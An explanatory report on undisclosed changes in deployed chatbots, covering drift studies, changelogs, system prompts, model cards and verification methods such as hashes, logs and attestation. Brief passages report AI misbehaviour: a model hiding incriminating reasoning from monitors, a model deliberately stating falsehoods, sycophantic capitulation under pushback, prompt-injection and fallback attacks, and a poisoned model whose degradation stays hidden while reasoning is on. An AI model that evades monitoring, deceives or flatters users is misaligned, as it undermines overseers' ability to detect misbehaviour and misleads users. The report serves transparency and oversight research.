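In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did systematically what reporters did by chance with America.gov. They wrote 573 questions about candidates, issues, voting and results, and combined them with 22 variations in wording to get 12,606 prompts. They sent these to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024.

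A model with web search should answer election questions differently when the race changes, such as when a candidate drops out. To separate these shifts from changes to the models, Cen and colleagues marked some questions as *endogenous*, meaning that the answer should not depend on the state of the race. If answers to those questions shift, someone has probably altered the model or something around it. A shift in answers to the *exogenous* questions could come from either campaign news or such an alteration.

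The team converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and tracked how far the answers moved. They found both gradual drift and sudden jumps. Some matched updates the providers had announced, and others had no known explanation. The researchers suggest that providers may have adjusted their safeguards after debates or scandals, but they could not trace the jumps to specific causes. The changes were often mild but persisted across many questions.

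An embedding shows that an answer changed, but not whether the change was in a fact, the tone or a disclaimer. Readers need the text to see what changed, and Cen and colleagues have published all of it. Their dataset is probably the closest thing to a public revision history of political answers, although it covers only about four months and only models released before July 2024.

The study also shows that users could easily mistake the effect of a prompt's wording for a change of version. Every model examined was at least somewhat sensitive to an opening line such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic", and the Gemini models were the most sensitive. Two users who compare screenshots from different months may therefore be seeing the effect of what each told the chatbot about themselves, so a fair comparison has to repeat the prompt word for word.

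### Moral judgments across released versions

Answers to questions about values can't be scored as right or wrong, so researchers look at which considerations a model favors. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Naser that traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Because these changes are between releases, they don't show whether a model drifts while its name stays the same.

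Other researchers disagree about how much models vary in their moral judgments. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, gave short moral scenarios to models on six platforms and found mostly stable profiles, both within and across models. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a survey from moral psychology and found that models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people, and that the gaps widened as models became more capable. Kirgis compared different models, so his result does not show drift in any one of them, but it suggests that a provider who swaps in a more capable model may also unintentionally change the moral advice users get.

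For open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can still test old versions. *The Moving Target* describes an audit of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma that ran five tests related to trustworthiness on three successive generations of each. Most of the tests were nonstandard variants, so the scores are not comparable with published ones. Across 180 evaluations of 200 items each, scores changed between generations by much more, on average, than chance would produce. This result held when the auditors left out any one test or any one family of models. A trust score from one generation's model card is therefore a poor guide to the next generation.

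Stable answers do not prove that a model has stayed the same, either. Kaplan trained an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until more than three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan made these changes deliberately, in a model far smaller than a commercial chatbot. If larger models behave similarly, a provider could release an altered model that passes the usual comparison but gives worse answers when someone turns off reasoning to save money.

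### When users feel that a model got worse

Many enthusiasts had been convinced for months before Chen and colleagues published their first results that GPT-4 was getting worse. Some believed that OpenAI had weakened it to save computation, which the company denied. The paper seemed to prove them right, but it contained no evidence about motive, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his coauthors were not alleging that OpenAI had weakened the model deliberately.

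Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing flaws that had always been there. He added that the lack of release notes "may be the biggest story here", because developers could not build dependable software on a service that changed in undocumented ways. Another explanation, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that regular users work out prompts that suit a model, and those prompts stop working when its behavior shifts. In an October 2023 presentation, they concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same abilities out of GPT-4. Users whose old prompts have just failed would find it hard to tell this apart from a worse model.

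Users can also detect a real change and judge it differently from researchers. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people complained that the new model was cold and had forgotten their rapport, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Kirgis and colleagues later found that GPT-5 flattered users about half as much in the app and disagreed with them more often. Users were probably complaining about the same change, which the researchers considered an improvement.

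## What do providers' changelogs tell the public?

A user who suspects that a chatbot has changed can look in the provider's changelog. OpenAI keeps at least four for ChatGPT: an API changelog for developers, *Model Release Notes*, *ChatGPT release notes* for the app, and a combined list for all its products. Most entries concern features, prices and retirements. In *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of the combined list, the entries for 10 to 13 November 2026 cover a payment wallet, email addresses, the countries where OpenAI processes data, business listings and the end of two voice modes, but not changes in the chatbot's answers.

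### Three entries about changed answers

When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, it wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that the model's answers were now easier to read, more natural in everyday conversation and better paced when users wanted practical help, with fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". It also announced that canvas, a workspace for editing documents and code, would no longer work with the model. Readers could tell the general direction of the style change, but OpenAI published no old and new answers to compare and did not mention whether facts, advice or refusals had also changed.

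The API changelog entry for 24 June has much less detail. OpenAI reported updating "chat-latest", which points to the Instant model used in ChatGPT, and recommended GPT-5.5 for production use, meaning software that customers depend on. The entry does not describe the model's answers, and the *Model Release Notes* have no entries between 28 May and 9 July.

Elsewhere, OpenAI described what appears to be the same update to GPT-5.5 Instant. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Instant now better understands what users actually want* quotes the company as writing that the model better identifies "the underlying goal behind a question" and should adapt when users push back instead of repeating its first approach. Android Authority's *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* reports that paying users got the update first and free users would get it within a day.

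The remark about users who push back would have been useful in the API changelog. Accepting a correction is good, but a chatbot that abandons a right answer under pressure shows a form of the sycophancy that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o. Someone running a medical information service on "chat-latest" would want to test for this, but nothing in the API entry suggested doing so.

Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an outside site's copy of the notes, reproduces the newest entry about an existing chatbot's answers, dated 29 October. OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and reduced "overly flattering language". It was unusually exact about who would get the update, which covered people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, and people who had not signed in. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it covered only the model that ChatGPT can switch to once they reach their message limit.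 A Plus subscriber who reached the limit could therefore notice a change in tone while the chatbot was still called GPT-6. On 30 October, OpenAI's list for the app still had no entry for this change, although it had one for larger usage allowances on the same day.

| | 28 May, GPT-5.5 Instant | 24 June, "chat-latest" | 29 October, GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers | Easier to read, more natural, fewer long or bulleted replies | Nothing | More concise, less flattering |
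| Size of the change | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who gets it | ChatGPT and API users | Developers who use the alias | Free, Go and signed-out users; Plus and Pro users past their limit |
| Component changed | Nothing | A new snapshot, without an identifier | Nothing |
| Access to the old version | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Some entries in the same API changelog are more precise. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster for API customers and that the model and its weights had not changed. On 30 July, it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Developers therefore get figures for changes in speed and price, but at most a description of changes in the models' answers.

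OpenAI reported in an August article that, in an internal test with financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The "chat-latest" changelog entry of 6 August, which seems to belong to the same update, has no such figure. The percentage is also hard to use without the starting rate, because the share of answers with errors could have fallen from 30 in 100 to about 10, or from 3 in 100 to about 1. It also doesn't show people who had used GPT-5.6 Sol since July how much that model had changed, because OpenAI compared it with a different model.

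The Decoder adds that the update changed GPT-5.6 Sol only in ChatGPT, not in ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for office tasks and programming. After the update, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two versions of the model.

Readers can sometimes recover a missing detail by combining lists. On 7 October, OpenAI pointed "chat-latest" to the newest model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, without naming the model. The app's release notes for the same day state that those plans use GPT-6 Sol. The alias therefore presumably points to a version of GPT-6 Sol, but readers can't tell which. Until March 2026, the alias would have helped a little because OpenAI included the model's generation in the name, as in "gpt-5.3-chat-latest".

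### Late, missing and edited entries

Some changes appear in the notes only after something has gone wrong. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back an o4-mini snapshot deployed less than a week earlier. The snapshot was meant to improve response length, but OpenAI's automated monitoring found an increase in content flags. The notes have no entry for the deployment, so readers learned of the snapshot only when OpenAI withdrew it. A month earlier, after the trouble with GPT-4o, the company had promised to communicate even subtle updates.

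OpenAI's entry of 4 February 2026 covers nearly four weeks of changes to "thinking time", the time a reasoning model spends before it answers. On 10 January, OpenAI lowered two of the settings for GPT-5.2 because users seemed to prefer faster responses, and it lowered the Extended setting too by mistake. On 3 February it made another small cut to the Standard setting, and the next day it restored Extended. People who had chosen Extended for more careful answers got less thinking time for 25 days. OpenAI may have written the entry in stages, but the notes have no separate entry for the January changes.

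Even so, this is one of the most informative entries in the notes. It identifies the component, dates each change, and separates the deliberate cuts from the accidental one. It omits only how large the changes were and how they affected answers. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* acknowledges that changes in how a model responds, "even when subtle, may affect workflows".

A vague entry can still help an investigator if it has a date. Kirgis and colleagues did not identify the update that made GPT-5 respond better to simulated delusions between August and October 2025. OpenAI's notes contain a plausible candidate, a version of GPT-5 Instant that the company began releasing on 3 October 2025 and had trained to detect signs of distress, calm the conversation and direct people to crisis resources. But the entry covers ChatGPT and names no snapshot, while the comparison over time used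 an API alias, so readers cannot tell whether the October conversations ran on the new version.

Providers can edit their changelogs after publishing them. In an August copy of OpenAI's API changelog, the entry for 7 August lists a model called "daybreak-red-latest". In a November copy, the name is "gpt-daybreak-red-latest", and OpenAI did not note the correction. OpenAI also slightly reworded two old entries in the *Model Release Notes* without marking the edits. These changes are harmless, but readers need a saved copy to notice them.

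Outside copies also help readers check the dates in a changelog. Releasebot records when it first detected each entry. It detected the entry about GPT-6's tone change on the entry's stated date, 29 October. An entry about retiring GPT-5.6 Sol was dated 23 November, but Releasebot first detected it on 3 December. Either Releasebot was slow to find that entry or OpenAI published it late under an earlier date.

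### Nine providers compared

Abraham and Bucknall compared providers more systematically with their Silent Updates Scorecard. It contains 29 questions in seven groups: version names, changelogs, the match between chatbot and API, the retirement of old models, the link between safety tests and released versions, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. They fixed the questions and scoring rules before applying them to nine API providers.

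A single rater scored the companies using public documentation and ordinary API access. The rater based the scores on more than 270 pieces of evidence, each with a source, an access date and an exact passage. Where a provider's current pages were insufficient or had changed, the rater used Internet Archive copies from up to a year earlier. A coauthor then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so the paper has no measure of how often two raters would have agreed.

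The average was 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum of 37.

| Provider | Points | Share of the points it could earn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% |
| xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek | 15 each | 40.5% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% |

Cohere comes out ahead of OpenAI by percentage because it has no comparable consumer chatbot, so two of the questions did not apply to it. Meta's low score may partly reflect restricted access, since its API was not fully open when the scoring took place. These totals are also a poor guide to the quality of a changelog. Only five of the 29 questions concern changelogs, while seven concern published safety tests, so a company with long safety reports can do well even if it logs few changes. The results for individual questions are more useful here:

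| What the provider publishes | Providers |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names in the API | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Documentation of a name that stays fixed to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Changes in behavior, by version | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A changelog feed that programs can read | 2 of 9 |
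| Updates to the chatbot's model, in the developers' changelog | 1 of 7 |
| The exact snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most of the nine providers in the paper do not document changes in behavior, though it gives the number that do as "four of nine" in words and 3/9 in the score beside it. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that providers log new models and prices much more reliably than changes to a model that people already use. OpenAI's lists follow the same pattern.

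Another rater might have scored the second-to-last row differently. Only Mistral earned the point, but OpenAI's "chat-latest" entries arguably serve the same purpose, because they give developers the dates on which the alias changed to match a new ChatGPT model. The last row is less open to dispute. None of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot is running it, and a general name such as "GPT-5" did not count.

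The longest documented example of an alias whose underlying model changes is "deepseek-chat", which the Chinese company DeepSeek has used continuously since May 2024. According to DeepSeek's release notes, as Abraham and Bucknall summarize them, the model behind the name changed across ten releases in 19 months. At one point DeepSeek upgraded both "deepseek-chat" and its programming alias, "deepseek-coder", to the same model, V2.5, and kept both names so that customers' software would continue to work. The notes recorded each switch, but a customer who did not read them would have received no warning, because the software would have kept running.

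Google documents that an "auto-updated alias" on Vertex AI, its cloud service, always points to the latest stable Gemini model. Developers therefore know in advance that the model will change, but to find out which model answered a question last March, they would need a dated list of what the alias pointed to.

### System prompts, line by line

Published system prompts are much closer to a real revision history, because they are ordinary text. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024. In April 2026, Willison had an AI coding tool split the archive into a separate file for each model and load the files into Git, a program that stores every version of a file and can compare any two. He dated each version to the day Anthropic published it. Anyone with the archive could do the same, but Anthropic could spare readers this work by publishing the comparisons itself.

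Anthropic has since made its archive of system prompts easier to use. Willison (2026) found on 2 September that each model now had its own page, and that readers could get a plain-text copy by adding ".md" to the address. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5 has the original prompt, dated 15 October 2025, and a revision dated 18 January 2026.

A diff usually marks removed text with a minus and added text with a plus. The diff below compares two factual statements about how Claude Fable 5 differs from Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model. The first line comes from Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5, released in June 2026, and the second from Anthropic's later prompt for Claude Opus 5.

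```
- [Fable 5] includes additional safety measures for dual-use capabilities
+ [Fable 5] has additional safety measures for biology, cybersecurity, and LLM R&D
```

"Dual-use" abilities are those that people can use for harmful as well as useful purposes, and "LLM R&D" is research on language models. Someone who asks Claude about the difference should now get a more specific answer. The diff does not show whether Anthropic changed the safety measures or only described them better. By November, its prompt for Opus 4.6 described the next pair, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, and listed only biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic may have dropped a safeguard or just shortened a sentence. A one-line explanation of each edit, like Wikipedia's edit summaries, could settle the question.

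The Opus 5 prompt also contains a short news report. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access to both on 12 June to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic explains in the prompt that these events happened after the model's training data ends, and instructs the model to confirm them if asked. Willison quoted the passage on his blog in August. A reader can make a good guess at how the passage affects answers, because without it the chatbot would have no information about the suspension unless it searched the web, and might answer that it never happened.

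Other edits would interest people who use chatbots for advice. Willison's comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 shows a new rule against giving precise diet or exercise guidance, such as numbers or targets, to users who show signs of disordered eating. Another addition lets the chatbot decline to give a one-word answer about a contested issue or person and give a longer one instead.

OpenAI also changes system prompts, but it describes the edits without publishing the text. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI announced a "Personality System Prompt Update" that would make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone. Readers could not tell which sentences had changed or whether the edit affected anything besides tone.

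Anthropic's archive has gaps too, such as the unpublished prompts for chats with web search on. Anthropic now mentions these in its notice about the archive, but it did not in an older version, whose readers could easily have assumed that the published prompt was the only one. Willison points out that the archive also omits the descriptions of the tools available to the model. When he asked the chatbot for them, it listed 23 tools, including ones for web search, weather and looking through past conversations. He adds that Anthropic does not publish prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork.

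In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products, but xAI had promised in May 2025 to put Grok's prompts on GitHub. GitHub automatically shows the differences between versions, so xAI's readers would not have to build their own history, as Willison did.

### Specifications record intentions

A *behavior specification* is a public document in which a provider sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec and keeps dated versions at separate web addresses, such as the 27 October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025). When OpenAI put the document's source on GitHub, it said it planned to publish new versions there regularly but would not write a blog post about each one. As with Anthropic's prompts, readers can compare two versions line by line.

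OpenAI's release notes summarize the main revisions. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI created a top level of rules that nobody can override in a conversation. In October it extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and in December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. In August 2026 it clarified how a model should handle a question with a false premise.

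The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behavior. The article describes the Spec as partly descriptive but also "a target for where we want model behavior to go", and says that models do not yet follow it perfectly. A new rule may therefore describe something the chatbot already does, something OpenAI is about to train it to do, or something it will not do reliably for months.

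Behavior can also change while the Spec stays the same. Between 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026, the *Model Release Notes* list no revision of the Spec but at least four changes to the style of models already in use. On 16 March, for example, OpenAI reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant. That entry is more useful than most because anyone with saved answers could count the phrases before and after the change.

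On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote much of its Model Spec. According to Releasebot's copy of the notes, the company reorganized it around five values, removed most of the detailed guidance on style, and replaced "the assistant" with "GPT" throughout. The change of name alone would change many lines in a diff without requiring the model to answer anything differently. On the same day, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for free users but did not change the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers, a difference that nobody could have predicted from the Spec.

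OpenAI describes a method for testing how well a model follows the Spec. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and OpenAI converts the median grade to a pass or a fail. The grader's instructions include the Spec, so a revision of the Spec could turn a pass into a fail even if the response stayed the same. To compare two versions of a chatbot fairly, OpenAI would have to grade both against the same edition of the Spec.

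## Can a model card be tied to the chatbot people use?

Providers use model cards to publish much of their evidence about how a chatbot behaves. The scores in a card help a ChatGPT user only if OpenAI tested the same system that answers the user's questions, and outsiders currently cannot confirm that it did.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed that developers publish a standard document with each trained model, to help prospective users compare models on fairness as well as accuracy and to help regulators work out what to ask. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) summarizes the proposed card as having nine sections, the first of which gives the model's version, its release date and the people responsible for it. Other sections cover the test data, the training data and how the developer calculated the scores. The 2019 paper's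 two sample cards described a program that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. For a smile detector, a version number and a date largely identify what the scores describe. A chatbot also has a system prompt, filters and perhaps a router, and the provider can change any of them after publishing the card.

### Comparisons with the previous model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, compares the new model mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. One test measures resistance to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The rate of successful resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about 2. OpenAI also reports that Astra gives safer replies to difficult requests and refuses fewer harmless ones. However, Astra has more control over its written reasoning and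 is less likely to put incriminating information there, which makes misbehavior harder to detect.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, compares Mythos 5.1 with other Claude models. Without access to outside sources, Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. It is also more likely than other recent Claude models to deliberately say something false when a system prompt asks it to and it judges the harm to be low. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro similarly reports how refusal rates and safety results changed from Gemini 3 Pro.

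These cards have become long enough that some readers look only for the differences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, wrote a kind of selective diff by hand for Anthropic's November card. He skips the summary of how Anthropic trained the model because it had not changed in any meaningful way. He reports that in a biology exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5.

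Readers cannot build a reliable history by comparing scores from old cards. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. It had updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August without changing the name. If that model's score differs between its own card and Astra's, the model may have changed, OpenAI may have revised the test or the grading, or the difference may be due to chance. OpenAI therefore advises against comparing most scores across cards. A fair comparison requires running both versions through the same test at about the same time, so the provider has to keep the old version.

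### Cards after the release date

Providers sometimes issue a new card when they update a model under the same name. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an update to two models that kept their names. It has sections on health, factual errors, deception and performance in cases that users had flagged. A developer who wanted to know how answers had changed would probably have learned more from this card than from that day's changelog entry for "chat-latest".

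Providers have no common rule about when an update needs a card. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they examined document new safety tests for major releases, but a change under an existing name may not count as a major release. OpenAI has also spread its description of GPT-5.2 over three documents. It introduced the model in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where it wrote that the safety measures were largely the ones it had described in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards.

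Model cards also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appeared on 9 June, and Anthropic added a changelog two days later. Most of the entries correct small errors, such as the wrong model name on some charts, but one records a change to the product. Anthropic had replaced its first safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models with one that passes the request to an Opus model. In the same revision, Anthropic removed a footnote about how models behaved under the earlier safeguard. Readers can learn about the switch from the changelog, but they need a saved copy of the first edition to read what Anthropic had written about the old safeguard.

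OpenAI's change log for the Astra card lists six revisions in September. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. The entry gives neither the old scores nor the new ones, so someone who had quoted the card in early September would know that the figures were wrong but not by how much.

### From a safety test to a live answer

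To rely on a model card, an outsider needs three links between the safety test and the answer on the screen. The provider must name the exact snapshot it tested, the API must return the same name with its answers, and the outsider must be able to verify that the system behind the name is the one the provider tested. Abraham and Bucknall call this a *chain of custody*, after the records police keep to show that nobody has swapped a piece of evidence. They could not complete the chain for any of the nine providers.

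| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Publishes safety test results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of models on sale at the same time | 6 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| Ties its usage policy to particular versions | 0 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model matches the tested one | 0 of 9 |

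Most providers therefore test their models and publish the results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a wider survey, found a similar gap between publishing results and letting others check them. Developers tended to disclose their evaluations but gave limited detail on methods, and outsiders had trouble reproducing the results. The index scored major developers out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies. Abraham and Bucknall add that disclosure after release was among the weakest areas in the index. The five companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

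Only Anthropic has partly succeeded in naming a snapshot. The name Opus 4.7 refers to a single snapshot, and Anthropic states in that model's card that it tested the final released version. But for some results on dangerous abilities, it reports the highest score among several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate how dangerous a model could be, but the score may come from a different snapshot than the one customers use.

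Tests by outside organizations can be harder to match to a release. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it on 9 November (METR, 2026). METR's observations date from 23 September, and another METR report calls the snapshot "Model 3 Early", a name that suggests Anthropic kept working on the model afterward. METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was well ahead of Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified, but the public cannot tell how much the model changed in the seven weeks before release.

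The third link fails at every provider because the provider's own software supplies the model name in an API response. For example, when Anthropic's servers misdirected requests for Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, customers could not have detected the fault from the name. They also could not use the name to detect a new filter or system prompt.

### Which system did the provider test?

OpenAI ran its main safety tests of Astra without the additional safeguards it uses in ChatGPT, to check the model's own behavior. The scores therefore would not change if OpenAI later made its filters stricter or looser. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai and found that the safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. This result is closer to what app users experience, but it applies only to that version of the prompt, and not to developers who use the API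 without it.

A chatbot's answer sometimes comes from a different model than the one named. Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on releasing Fable 5, that its safeguards would pass questions on some topics to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, on average in under 5% of sessions. When Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July, users complained that it had got worse. The developer who blogs as paddo writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that an outside testing firm needed a day to trace the problem to these handovers, and that the weights had not changed.

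Anthropic's figures for the next version indicate how much safeguards can matter. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but according to paddo, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test in which a model performs tasks by typing commands. The safeguards against cyberattacks had interfered with unrelated tasks. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 got through while the fallback model was answering. Anyone judging the safety of Fable 5.1 therefore also has to consider the fallback model, which has a different name and its own card.

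A third company may also run the model. Microsoft's Azure service, unlike OpenAI's own API, applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, so the same prompt may be refused on one service and answered on the other. Together AI discloses that it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at reduced numerical precision, while Groq runs the same weights without disclosing the precision. Hosting companies can also help with historical comparisons. Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku until 10 September 2026, 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API.

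### The GPT-5 example

Abraham and Bucknall trace the connection between model card and chatbot for GPT-5, one of the best-documented models in their sample. OpenAI published a forty-page model card with safety scores by category for several variants. OpenAI calls the two main variants "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" and presents them as successors to GPT-4o and o3.

An auditor who wants to check one of these scores can use a dated snapshot from the API, "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI does not state in the card which snapshot it tested. A lower score could result from a difference in the snapshot, the questions or the safeguards. The auditor also cannot tell which edition of OpenAI's usage policies governed the tested model, because the policies apply to the whole service. OpenAI's terms of use restrict tests by people building a competing system.

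The dated snapshot is probably a version of gpt-5-thinking, because OpenAI writes in the card that the API gives developers direct access to the thinking model. The other variant, gpt-5-main, is harder to match. Developers could use the model that answered ordinary ChatGPT questions through the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest", but Kirgis and colleagues found that its behavior had changed by October 2025, so OpenAI's launch scores for gpt-5-main may no longer have applied.

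OpenAI could fix the first link with almost no effort by printing the dated model name beside each score. The other links require technical evidence, which engineers already have several ways to produce.

### Content hashes and system fingerprints

A *content hash* is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character hash whether the file contains one sentence or hundreds of gigabytes of model weights. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

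Replicate, a company that runs models for other developers, identifies each deployment by such a hash and keeps old versions available. A tester can record the hash with the results, request the same hash a year later, and run the test again. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other hosts or any of the nine providers. They conclude that providers could tie tests to fixed versions if they chose to. However, the tester cannot see inside Replicate's servers and has to trust that the package with that hash produced the answers.

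A provider could publish a hash of its weights while keeping the weights secret. A regulator that later gained access to the weights could hash them and check whether the result matched the published hash. System prompts are short and partly predictable, so an outsider could hash guesses until one matched. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing it, and revealing the string only to inspectors. To cover a whole chatbot, the provider would list separate hashes for the weights, prompt, filters and routing rules, then hash the list.

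A hash shows that something changed, but not how the change affects answers. ConductAtlas (2026), a small site that tracks companies' documents, recorded a new hash for the web page of OpenAI's GPT-5 card on 5 September 2026. According to the site, OpenAI had only changed some links and references, and the safety assessment was the same. The hash would also have changed if OpenAI had rewritten every score. Similarly, correcting a typo in a chatbot's system prompt would produce a new hash, as would adding a ban on political questions. Answers can also vary while every hash stays the same, because of batching and rounding or because a web page the chatbot reads has changed.

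In November 2023, OpenAI's API began returning a weaker kind of identifier called a "system fingerprint", a short code for the configuration that produced the answer. Developers could use it with a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in picking tokens. If they repeated a request with the same seed and settings and got a different answer, a new fingerprint would suggest that OpenAI had changed something. The same fingerprint would make a change on OpenAI's side less likely, though answers could still differ slightly.

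Outsiders cannot recompute this fingerprint from a file, as they could a content hash. OpenAI decides which changes produce a new one, and readers cannot look up what a fingerprint means in a model card. The fingerprint also gives no information to people using the ChatGPT app. It is mainly useful for warning developers to run their tests again.

### Append-only public logs

A provider that publishes hashes on an ordinary web page can later replace them. An *append-only log* makes such changes detectable, because its operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter old ones without leaving evidence. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the real website. Google engineers designed it after intruders broke into the Dutch company DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google's sites in 2011.

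When a company issues a certificate, it submits a copy to public logs, which return signed receipts. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without receipts. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

The log's operator computes a hash for each entry, hashes these hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, the *root*. Altering any old entry would change the root. The operator signs and publishes the root regularly, so anyone who saved an earlier one can ask for proof that the current log still contains all the old entries in their original order. The proofs are small. In a log with a million entries, a reader needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that a particular entry is included, because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes and a million is roughly 2 to the power of 20.

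For chatbots, such a log would settle disputes about dates and wording. If OpenAI had logged its release notes, readers could have seen the original wording that it later corrected without notice, and found out when the entry dated 23 November 2026 really appeared.

However, a provider could log one system prompt and run another, or leave a change out of the log. Certificate Transparency works partly because browsers reject unlogged certificates, but nothing comparable stops people from using a chatbot with an unlogged prompt. A dishonest operator could also show different readers different versions of the log, and they would discover this only by comparing the roots they had received.

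### Hardware attestation

*Hardware attestation* can show that a computer is running a logged version. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into a chip and vouches for the matching public key. As the computer starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, and the chip stores the hashes. A user's device then sends the computer a random number. The chip signs this number together with the stored hashes, and the device checks the signature and compares the hashes with a public list. Because the number is new each time, the provider cannot reuse an old reply from a machine that ran the listed software.

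Apple combines attestation with an append-only log in Private Cloud Compute, a system it announced in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple logs the hashes of the software on these servers and lets researchers inspect the software. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Apple designed the log to protect privacy by helping researchers check what happens to users' data. To learn how answers differ between two releases, someone would still have to test both.

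A chatbot provider could adapt this design by printing the hash of the tested system in the model card, entering it in a public log, and having its servers attest to the same hash when they answer. The app would automatically check that the hashes match and could link to the card. This would give users their first evidence, beyond the provider's word, that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

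Attestation covers only what the computer measures. If the server loads the system prompt after starting up, engineers have to add a separate step to hash it. They also have to measure the filters and the router, which may run on other machines. Users must also trust the chip's manufacturer. In October 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could extract signing keys from some Intel machines, and a provider or its cloud company has that access.

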